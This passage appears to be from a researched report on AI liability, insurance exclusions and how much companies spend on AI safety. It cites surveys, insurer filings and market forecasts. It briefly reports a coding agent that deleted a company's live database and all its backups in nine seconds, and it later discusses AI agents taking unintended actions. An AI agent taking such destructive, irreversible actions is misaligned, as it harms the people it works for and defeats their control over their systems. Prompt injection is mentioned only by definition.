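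Insurers may also be recording AI losses as other kinds of claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Allianz's finding that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that it isn't among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Allianz says many AI losses end up as claims under cyber, product-liability or directors' insurance. For example, if an employee used a chatbot without permission to write a faulty contract, the claim might never mention AI. Some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies (*Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Tom's Hardware), so deployers may find out about some of these losses only when an insurer refuses to pay.

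### What large companies say they have lost

In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 99% of senior executives said their company had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. The survey, conducted in August and September 2025, covered 975 executives in 21 countries, all at companies with annual revenue of more than $1 billion.

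The survey shows what executives believe, and EY did not check their answers against company accounts. The most common problems they reported were failure to comply with AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company could count the cost of rewriting its AI policy as a loss even if nobody was harmed. EY also sells advice on managing AI risk, and it used the survey to argue that companies that govern AI well get better results from the technology.

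Even if the $4.4 million figure is right, it is at most 0.44% of revenue for companies of this size. A typical cyber incident in Romanosky's earlier study cost a similar share of revenue.

A survey by the standards body BSI had similar results to EY's. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that BSI found in October 2026 that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year. Fewer than half had a formal process for managing such incidents. BSI sells training and certification, so, like EY, it benefits if companies take these failures seriously. Mills also describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds.

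EY's survey of executives and RAND's databases can both be accurate because they cover different losses. A company that loses its database will report the loss in a survey even if nobody sues, but it might never notice that its AI unfairly rejected 500 job applicants.

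## Can insurers turn AI liability into safety requirements?

A company can buy insurance that covers most of the cost of AI lawsuits. Because the insurer would have to pay those costs, it may demand precautions before it sells the policy. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard.

The company in the earlier example had a 50% chance of a $10 million breach and spent $607,000 on security when it bore the whole loss. Suppose it buys insurance that pays 80% of any loss, at a price that doesn't depend on its security. It now bears only a fifth of the loss, so its best budget falls to $216,000. Going back to $607,000 would cost the company another $391,000 and save it only $175,000 in expected losses. But it would also cut the insurer's expected payouts by about $699,000. If the insurer offered a $500,000 discount for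 the extra security, both would come out ahead, but the insurer would have to know whether the company's security really was better.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several ways insurers can get customers to reduce their risk. They can inspect a customer, charge it according to its risk, or refuse to cover it until it takes certain precautions. They can also make it pay the first part of every loss, and reject a claim if it broke the policy's terms. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers and bases its premiums partly on a score from plant inspections. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the US government did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers have good reason to do this because, once they have sold a policy, they gain directly from any further reduction in risk, as an article from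 the Institute for Law & AI points out.

The evidence that this outweighs moral hazard is mixed. One study that Trout cites found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in the hope of a discount, became 30% safer. Another found that car insurance made drivers less careful. Pollution insurance seems to reduce rare, serious accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research.)

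### Twenty years of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. The government hoped insurers would reward good computer security as fire insurers reward companies for installing sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but insurers never began rewarding good security.

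Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. They asked whether an applicant encrypted its data, installed software fixes regularly, and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to every question and still have encrypted its data badly or left a few old accounts protected only by a password. One such gap can be enough for an attacker to get in, as happened at Change Healthcare.

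Because insurers couldn't measure a customer's security, most set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. A hospital that doubled its security budget would pay about the same premium as before. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their assessments undemanding. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection could lose the customer to a rival that required only a form.

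Insurers also lacked good data on which precautions worked. Companies had to report leaks of personal data but few other cyberattacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Even an insurer's own claims files didn't always show what protection a victim had. Insurers often supplied the lawyers who oversaw investigations, and some of those lawyers didn't want the details on record in case someone used them in a lawsuit. Leaving out the details reduced the company's liability but made the next attack harder to prevent.

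In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurance may have encouraged the attackers. Trout compares ransomware cover to kidnap insurance because in both cases a criminal who expects an insurer to pay can demand a larger ransom.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helped companies cover the cost of attacks and avoid liability for them, but did little to prevent attacks. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury much the same. Reported losses from internet crime rose over these years, which fits this view. But Schwarcz and Wolff's two articles mostly describe how insurers behaved. They don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so they can't show how many attacks insurance prevented.

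The best evidence on the other side is that, after the ransomware losses, many insurers began refusing to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication or backups that an attacker couldn't reach. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits such requirements with raising standards across the industry. It also says that companies with better security pay lower premiums, which contradicts Schwarcz and Wolff. But requirements can work even if they are right about premiums, because an insurer can refuse customers who lack multi-factor authentication without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk.

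The insurer does need to know that the check is in place. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics maker that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall and not its servers. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. Cases like this give companies a reason to answer honestly, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

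Trout also defends cyber insurers' record on pricing. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. That share jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, and then fell back to its earlier level. This record shows that insurers can make money from cyber risk, but not that their customers became safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $70 million can cut its payout share from 70% to 35% by doubling its prices, even if claims stay the same.

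### Sixty insurers ask to exclude AI

Most current business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Insurers call this silent cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it in policies for professional mistakes, injuries to the public, cyberattacks and lawsuits against directors. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies. The figure comes from a report by AIUC, which benefits if companies decide they need a separate AI policy.

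Insurers are now trying to limit this exposure. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, September 2026). LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) reports that insurers have won such approvals in all 50 states.

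Most of the filings use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language for much of the American industry. Since January 2026 it has offered three exclusions for general-liability policies, which cover a company when it injures someone or damages their property. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar wrongs, and the third applies to separate policies that cover finished products and completed work. In July ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

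The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a client sued an accountant over a mistake in a tax return and falsely alleged that the accountant had used a chatbot, the accountant's insurer could refuse to cover the lawsuit because of that allegation alone.

These filings don't show how many companies have lost coverage. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Nobody has a national count of policies with an AI exclusion, because each state regulator sees only the filings in its own state.

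CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that checks 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations, about 80%, as excluded. That percentage overstates the lack of cover, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. Even if exactly one kind of policy fully covered each risk, the table would still mark 98 combinations as excluded.

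Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims. But a company with silent cover can't be sure its claim will succeed. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

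### Does losing cover make a company more careful?

An exclusion could raise safety spending by making the company bear the loss again. In the worked example, it would raise the best budget from $216,000 back to $607,000. But this happens only if the company notices the exclusion. Fenwick warns that insurers may put one in a revised definition or an application question instead of under an obvious heading. A company that misses it will bear the loss itself while taking only as much care as if it were insured.

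Exclusions also do little to make a company more careful if it can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose the company in the example has only $1 million to lose. It would lose all of that in a $10 million breach, whether it owed $2 million with the policy or the full $10 million without it, so its best budget is about $124,000 in both cases. Economists call a company judgment-proof when its assets and insurance can't cover the damages. An exclusion wouldn't change this company's budget, but its victims would lose the $8 million the insurer would have paid.

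An exclusion makes no difference for many everyday AI mistakes, because general-liability insurance doesn't usually cover a wrong answer about a refund or the fine that might follow. The invented retailer therefore has the same reason to test its chatbot as before. An exclusion could have more effect on companies that sell to other businesses, since many business customers won't deal with a supplier that can't prove it has insurance. Such a supplier has a strong incentive to find cover and meet the insurer's conditions.

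Nobody seems to have measured whether companies spend more on AI safety after insurers exclude AI risks from their policies. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, over 90% wanted cover designed for AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Many companies would apparently rather pay an insurer to cover the risk again, so the effect on safety will depend on what that insurer requires.

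### Policies that come with an audit

Insurers selling the new AI policies differ considerably in how closely they examine the AI. Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. It therefore has to assess the system before setting a price, which is easier for a tool with one measurable task than for a chatbot that can discuss anything.

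AIUC insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer. To qualify, a company must pass an audit against AIUC's own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers retest the agent every quarter. This is much closer to the inspections nuclear insurers carry out than to the questionnaires cyber insurers use. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. But AIUC is too new to have several years of claims data, so nobody can tell yet whether companies that pass its audit cause less harm.

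Armilla, another specialist, covers invented answers and poor performance for up to $25 million. The insurer CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley now ask customers how they govern their AI. AXA XL covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so its cover wouldn't help a retailer whose chatbot runs on another company's model.

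Prices for these policies are hard to find. Trout gives yearly premiums of 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout for typical insurance against technology errors, and 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. At the technology-error rates, $50 million of cover would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year. If a $100,000 audit cut the premium by a third, it would pay for itself only at companies with premiums above $300,000.

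The maximum payouts are small partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $5 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay an average of $50 million a year, and its payouts will exceed $100 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use the same model and one fault would trigger claims from all of them, the average is still $50 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion.

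Developers have even more trouble finding enough cover. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Anthropic has warned investors that the industry might be unable to insure against a catastrophe.

### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout expects insurance to improve safety most when the customers are a few large companies and the possible losses are enormous. An insurer with 10,000 small customers can't afford to inspect each one, and if their losses are small, it can wait for claims and adjust its prices. An insurer that could owe billions after one accident has to study the risk in advance. Insurers that specialise in one industry are also better at improving safety, especially mutuals, which belong to their own customers. Members of a mutual help pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason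 to monitor each other's safety.

An insurer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the liability rule. If companies pay only when they were negligent, an insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers, and it has little interest in research that would raise the standard of reasonable care. Under strict liability, arguing that the company was careful doesn't help, so preventing the accident becomes more attractive. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI policy that insurance may achieve very little if companies aren't liable.

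Trout recommends making insurance compulsory for a few leading AI developers, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because a captive would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, and that they would probably refuse to sell more than $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of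 2026.

Collecting enough money in time could be harder. A mutual with five members, each paying $200 million a year, would need two years of premiums to pay one full claim, and more if an accident involved several members. In its early years, it would have to buy its own insurance or get government help.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because they did so badly with ordinary computer security. Trout accepts that this will be difficult but thinks insurers could still require specific precautions. Even premiums based only on a company's size would discourage it from expanding a dangerous activity. But such premiums would work like a tax, which a developer could lower by releasing fewer models but not by testing each one better.

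Trout also warns against a weaker law that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, and other insurers would mostly wait for claims, leaving a market much like the one for cyber insurance.

### Allen's plan for building the market

In the CSIS report, Allen makes four proposals, each aimed at something that makes AI hard to insure.

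Allen would start with a national database of AI incidents at NIST. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, as American pilots report near misses. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who otherwise disagree with Allen about insurance, also want compulsory reporting. The database would help insurers estimate how often a type of AI fails and what the failures cost, but they would still need some way to judge each customer.

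Allen also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, identify the gaps in coverage these leave, and make insurers declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began phasing in a similar rule for cyber risk in 2020. Some insurers would probably respond with new exclusions, but companies would at least learn of them before an accident. Requiring insurers to declare what they cover is the cheapest way to deal with exclusions that companies don't notice.

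For catastrophes, Allen proposes government support modelled on American nuclear insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report on silent cover, sketches a version in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool pays the next tens of billions, and the government pays only for losses beyond that. The order matters because government money can also create moral hazard. Under the American terrorism-insurance programme, the government pays most losses above a threshold and often recovers the money through surcharges on later business policies, according to AI Frontiers' *We don’t need to wait for an AI disaster*, so careful companies pay for losses they did nothing to cause.

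Allen's last proposal is that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers don't have to rely on questionnaires. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organisations from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's research. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks shopped around for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license these inspectors, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk.

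How much money the insurer has at risk depends on how much legal protection a company gets for passing the inspection. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a company with a verified system is not liable for the harms the inspection covered. To overcome this presumption, a victim would need more than proof of ordinary carelessness. They would need strong evidence that the company acted with intentional misconduct, misled the inspectors or hid a serious risk it found later. The company and its insurer would then have less to lose from an accident, so the insurer would have little reason to require more than the inspectors did.

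## Do companies that use AI spend as much on its safety as on security and privacy?

Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI safety. An insurer that audits a customer's AI can see which precautions the customer pays for, but everyone else has to rely on market forecasts and surveys. Their figures for spending on protecting AI systems range from a tenth of a cent to almost nine cents for every dollar spent on AI.

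### A $2.8 billion market

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that buyers worldwide would spend $2.8 billion in 2026 on securing AI, its category for tools that protect and govern AI systems. Some of these tools defend a company's AI applications against attack, and others control how employees use AI services. Governance platforms keep an inventory of a company's AI systems and check them against laws and internal rules. Gateways control what passes between a company's software and the AI models it uses. These four types make up just over half of the total, and Gartner labels the rest "other".

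In May, Gartner (2026) forecast total AI spending of $2.6 trillion for the year, and $2.8 billion is about 0.1% of that. It is about 4.4% of the $64 billion that Gartner (2026) forecast in July for AI models and platforms alone.

| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Securing AI as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | $2.6 trillion | 0.1% |
| AI software, models and platforms | $524 billion | 0.5% |
| AI models and platforms only | $64 billion | 4.4% |

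Cybersecurity takes about 3.9% of all IT spending by Gartner's figures. Because that is a share of the total, the closest equivalent for AI is the first row, although the last row seems to match cybersecurity. The $64 billion also leaves out AI software, such as the assistant built into an office package, which companies have to secure too.

The first row is also a flawed comparison for deployers, because more than half of the $2.6 trillion is for infrastructure, which technology companies mostly buy. A retailer with a chatbot, for example, doesn't buy the chips that run it. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) adds that the total counts a chip once by itself and again as part of a server. The middle row is probably the fairest comparison for deployers. Spending on securing AI would have to be about $20 billion, seven times the forecast, to reach 3.9% of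 the amount in that row.

A separate survey supports a low figure. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked American executives in March what their firms would spend on AI this year, including software, hardware, training and IT support. The average was $2,068 per employee, or about $280 billion for all private firms in the United States. Even if those firms bought every product for securing AI sold worldwide, those purchases would make up only 1% of their AI spending.

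Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow by 83% in 2026 and AI spending as a whole by 47%, which would increase the share spent on security. But spending on securing AI would still be comparatively small in 2030. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects companies to spend $16.4 billion on it that year and $1.08 trillion on software that includes AI agents, or about $66 on that software for every dollar on securing AI.

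### What the market figures leave out

Gartner's forecast covers products, so it leaves out what a company pays its own employees to test a chatbot or its own lawyers to negotiate with the chatbot's supplier. It probably also leaves out most ordinary security tools that also protect AI systems. For example, a login system that stops employees from opening customer records can stop an AI agent from opening them too, but the company buys it as a login system. Some protection also comes with the model, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests and includes the cost of that training in the model's price.

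Staff time could be the largest omission. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) surveyed 237 leaders at American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 63% said they required a person to validate what AI agents produce, up from 22% a year earlier. Checking 10,000 refunds a month at one minute each would take an employee about 167 hours, or one full-time job, and the salary would appear in the customer-service budget.

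Even if the tools were only a quarter of what companies spend on protecting AI, the total would be about $11 billion, or 2.2% of spending on AI software, models and platforms. That is still below the 3.9% for security, which also excludes in-house staff.

In another way, $2.8 billion is too high, because much of that spending does little for people outside the company. For example, a tool that stops an employee from pasting a confidential contract into a chatbot protects the company's secrets, but it would not stop the retailer's chatbot from misleading a shopper about a refund.

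Gartner's larger forecast of $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity" in 2026 includes the $2.8 billion, but the rest is for security products that use AI to protect a company's computers in general, such as software that searches network traffic for signs of an intruder. Counting these products as AI safety would make the total about 18 times as large as it should be.

Gartner has also published two different figures for spending on AI governance in 2026. *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, put the spending at $492 million. The August forecast has $275 million for governance platforms. Neither publication explains the difference. Gartner might have lowered its estimate, but the predicted growth rates also differ. Spending roughly doubles by 2030 in the February forecast, whereas it rises by 68% in 2027 alone in the August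 one.

The most likely explanation is that different analysts counted different products as governance. The August table may count some governance products under "other", and Software Strategies Blog mentions a third Gartner category, for monitoring and governance tools, that reaches $3.9 billion in 2030. Whether the figure is $275 million or $492 million hardly affects the comparison with security, because both are less than 0.1% of spending on AI software, models and platforms.

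### What executives say they spend

Executives report much higher figures. IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*, a survey of 915 executives published in October 2025, found that organisations spent 7.0% of their AI budgets on AI ethics in 2024 and expected to spend 8.6% in 2025. These shares are not far below the 10.9% of IT budgets that went to security in the IANS survey.

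However, the two percentages are shares of very different amounts. The organisations in IBM's survey estimated that AI took 10% to 12% of their IT spending, so 8.6% of their AI spending would be roughly 1% of the IT budget. The 2,360 executives surveyed by BCG (2026) expected their companies to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026. If 8.6% of that went to ethics, ethics spending would be about 0.15% of revenue, around a fifth of the share of revenue that companies in the IANS survey spend on security.

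Gartner's and IBM's figures could both be right. Suppose the invented retailer's chatbot costs NZ$200,000 a year to run. The NZ$15,000 testing programme is 7.5% of that, which is close to IBM's average, but Gartner would count none of it if the retailer's own staff did the testing.

The 7% figure is still open to doubt. IBM defines AI ethics broadly enough to include privacy, inclusion and environmental sustainability. Only 43% of the organisations had adopted AI ethics principles, even partly, and only 35% had a dedicated team. Yet about three-quarters said they spent at least 6% of their AI budget on ethics. Roughly a third must therefore have spent that much without adopting any principles, which is possible but odd. IBM also sells AI governance software, and its ethics board sponsored the research.

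People who run governance programmes report much smaller sums. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people. Where privacy or legal teams led AI governance, 66% had an AI governance budget under $100,000. The median privacy budget in the same survey was $375,000. This is one of the better comparisons available because the same people answered both questions.

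Those AI budgets probably exclude most staff salaries. Respondents expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the next year, and a single lawyer's $150,000 salary would exceed a $100,000 budget. Only 10 of 671 organisations said they would need no additional staff.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a more recent survey of about 500 organisations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. It asked about investment in responsible AI, which includes hiring specialists, buying or building technical systems, and paying for legal services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) breaks down the results by revenue. Of organisations with revenue below $1 billion, 80% expected to invest less than $5 million, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more.

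These sums are far larger than IAPP's. Most of the organisations below $1 billion expected to invest at least $1 million, while most of IAPP's respondents had budgets under $100,000. Part of the difference may be because spending grew in the more than a year and a half between the surveys, and McKinsey's definition is broader. McKinsey also surveyed people who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in it, so it would have missed many organisations where nobody has that job.

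These surveys provide little information about the typical small business. In the survey by Barrero and colleagues, more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026. At that rate, a firm with 50 employees would spend at most $10,000, and 8.6% of that is $860, which might pay for a day of a consultant's time. Such a firm has to rely mainly on whatever protection its suppliers build in.

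### Policies are ahead of controls

Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. But a company can have a policy on AI safety without a budget for it, or a budget without working precautions.

The security company Thales surveyed 3,120 people in 20 countries, and 30% reported a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* (2026). IDC's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2026) found that 78% of organisations claimed to trust AI fully, but only 40% had invested in making it demonstrably trustworthy.

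Companies can be confident in their AI governance without being well prepared. Schellman, which sells AI compliance audits, reports in *Enterprise Reality* (2026) that 74% of more than 500 American business leaders thought their organisation could pass one, although only 27% called their governance programme fully mature. Finance chiefs are more cautious. Deloitte (2026) surveyed 200 of them in the second quarter of 2026, at North American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 43% felt confident in their AI governance.

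The most detailed figures on controls come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the results with the previous year's:

| Precaution | Previous study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
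| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Employee training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Testing by simulated attack | 22% | 25% |

Ponemon studies different organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random, so the declines don't prove that any company dropped a precaution. Only 32% had a finished AI governance policy, while 33% were still writing one and 35% had none. The 35% is about three times Stanford HAI's 11%, probably because Ponemon looked for organisations with breaches and McKinsey looked for people who work on AI governance.

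In the 2026 study, 21% of the organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13%. Incidents involving prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, cost an average of $5.9 million, compared with $5.0 million for all breaches.

The most common types of AI incident involved badly configured cloud systems and attacks through connected software, at 27% each. A company could reduce both risks without buying anything labelled AI security. Security incidents involving AI tools that employees used without their employer's approval rose from 20% to 43%, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine.

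IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Across all organisations in the study, 40% had access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same thing, about 48% of the organisations without an AI-related breach had such controls, compared with 8% of those with one. This gap may exist partly because better-run companies have both tighter controls and fewer breaches, or because companies that have just suffered a breach judge their controls more harshly.

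IBM sells access-control products, which gives it an interest in the result. The study is also about attacks on companies, so it can't show how many companies test whether their AI treats customers fairly or gives correct advice.

Even at technology companies, 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, according to an EY survey of American technology executives reported in BriefGlance's *AI Governance Lags as Tech Companies Race to Autonomous Systems*. EY's estimate of AI losses came from a different survey.

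### Which risks get attention

McKinsey's survey asked organisations which AI risks were relevant to them and which they were actively reducing. Stanford HAI gives the results for 15 risks, including these:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively reducing |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Breaking regulations | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| AI taking unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
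| Unfair treatment | 30% | 22% |

The pattern broadly fits the idea that companies spend where harm costs them money. An inaccurate AI system inconveniences the company that uses it, and almost as many organisations were working to reduce that risk as considered it relevant. Unfair treatment mostly hurts other people, such as job applicants who may never find out why they were rejected. The share of organisations working to reduce unfair treatment fell from 29% to 22% in a year, while the share working on inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points.

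Unintended actions by AI fit this pattern less well. An AI agent that deletes a database hurts its own company first, but only 29% of organisations were reducing the risk of unintended actions. That may be because the risk is newer and harder to control, and because some organisations that worry about it have not deployed agents yet.

Finance chiefs also worry about the AI problems that lead to lawsuits. In Deloitte's survey, their most common external concern about AI was litigation over protected or private content, named by 43%. RAND's count suggests that such cases mainly target developers, so the finance chiefs may be worrying about a risk that falls mainly on other companies. Only 25% named mistakes by AI among their main internal concerns.

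### Are banks more careful?

Financial services companies score higher than most sectors for responsible AI in McKinsey's survey, and so do technology, media and telecommunications companies. Close supervision and plenty of practice at checking models may help explain the banks' scores. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have their models independently validated. Most technology, media and telecommunications companies have no such supervisor, but many of them sell AI to other businesses, and those customers may be asking for the same checks that a regulator would.

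Banks also spend more on AI. In BCG's survey, financial institutions planned to spend 2.0% of revenue on it in 2026, and industrial companies 0.8%. If a bank and an industrial company each put 7% of that towards safety, the bank would spend two and a half times as much on safety per dollar of revenue without taking any more care over each system. Comparing only their safety budgets would make the bank look more careful than it is.

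Companies can also be cautious by using less AI. KPMG surveyed 100 American leaders in banking and 100 in technology. AI deployment was 47% among the banks, compared with 80% for AI agents among the technology companies. A bank that keeps AI agents away from customers' accounts avoids the risk of giving them access, but this caution wouldn't appear in its safety budget. Banks may also be slower for other reasons, such as old computer systems.

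One of IBM's case studies describes the kind of work that market figures leave out. A team at a global financial company reviewed a credit-scoring model used in setting loan prices. It checked whether each of the model's 165 inputs had a plausible causal link to a borrower's ability to repay, and removed three that did not. This work protects borrowers, and most of its cost is presumably employees' time. The company's head of AI governance justified such work partly by the risk to the company's reputation.

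Fines for mishandling automated decisions can be small. IBM mentions a Berlin bank that paid €300,000 after its automated system rejected a credit application without the explanation that GDPR requires. A large bank might spend more than that on a year's salaries for a team to review its models. A bank that reviews its models anyway is probably concerned about its banking supervisor and its reputation as well as the fine.

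None of these surveys compares similar AI systems in regulated and unregulated companies, such as a bank and an online shop that both use the same model to answer customers' questions. That comparison would provide better evidence on banks.

### Do losses and laws make companies spend more?

If losses make companies spend more, budgets should rise after a breach. IBM found that more than half of organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after a breach, an 88% increase on the year before. But the study reports plans rather than actual spending, and it has no comparison group of companies without a breach. It also found that, for most AI precautions, fewer organisations used them than the year before.

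Another IBM chart presents the share of organisations planning to increase security spending as 64% before and 85% after, but the increase is less impressive than it looks because the two figures cover different groups. The 64% covers all of the original 602 organisations. Researchers went back to them in May, and 456 responded. The 85% covers only the roughly 356 respondents that knew about the threat from the most advanced AI models.

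But 85% of 356 is about 303 organisations, or 66% of everyone who responded in May. The overall share rose by only two percentage points if none of the other 100 planned an increase, and to 88% if all of them did. The survey results don't distinguish between these cases, and the question was about security in general.

Laws give companies a reason to spend. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of organisations said GDPR influenced how they handled responsible AI, 43% said the EU's AI Act did, and only 12% named no regulation or standard. Yet 21% named a US presidential executive order on AI, slightly more than the year before, although the government had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Some may have meant a later order, but others may have named rules they had heard of rather than rules that changed their budgets.

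The AI Act is probably not the main cause, because Europe is not well ahead of other regions. European organisations scored an average of 2.3 out of 4 for responsible AI, compared with 2.2 in North America and 2.5 in the Asia–Pacific region. Scores rose by 0.3 points in a year in both Europe and the Asia–Pacific region, and by 0.1 in North America. However, many of these organisations sell in several regions and may follow European rules everywhere, which would hide some of the law's effect.

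In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products until August 2028. The delay offers a better test of whether companies were spending mainly to meet the deadline. If they were, those with high-risk systems should now cut back or delay spending, while others carry on as before. Privacy budgets rose before GDPR's deadline and fell after it. No survey described here is recent enough to show whether AI budgets reacted to the delay.

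Some of the spending that AI prompts goes into privacy and security budgets. In Cisco's latest privacy survey, 90% of organisations were expanding their privacy programmes mainly because of AI, according to ITPro's *AI is “forcing a fundamental shift” in data privacy and governance* (2026). A slide from BCG (2026), based on a March survey of 302 security chiefs, attributes growth in cybersecurity spending to AI and compliance requirements. Neither survey shows how much of the spending goes to protecting people from AI and how much to protecting the company.

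Another test could be to check whether public companies that warn investors about AI in their annual reports also spend more on AI safety. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be difficult because companies don't report that spending separately.

Many companies say they spend for commercial reasons. In IBM's ethics survey, the largest group saw AI ethics as a way to stand out from competitors, and the second-largest wanted employees to trust AI enough to use it. IBM reports that the quarter of organisations spending the largest share on ethics earned 30% more operating profit from AI than the quarter spending the least. McKinsey finds that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI are more likely to profit from AI. But large companies that already make money from AI can afford more safety work, so we can't tell from these figures whether the spending or the profit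 came first.

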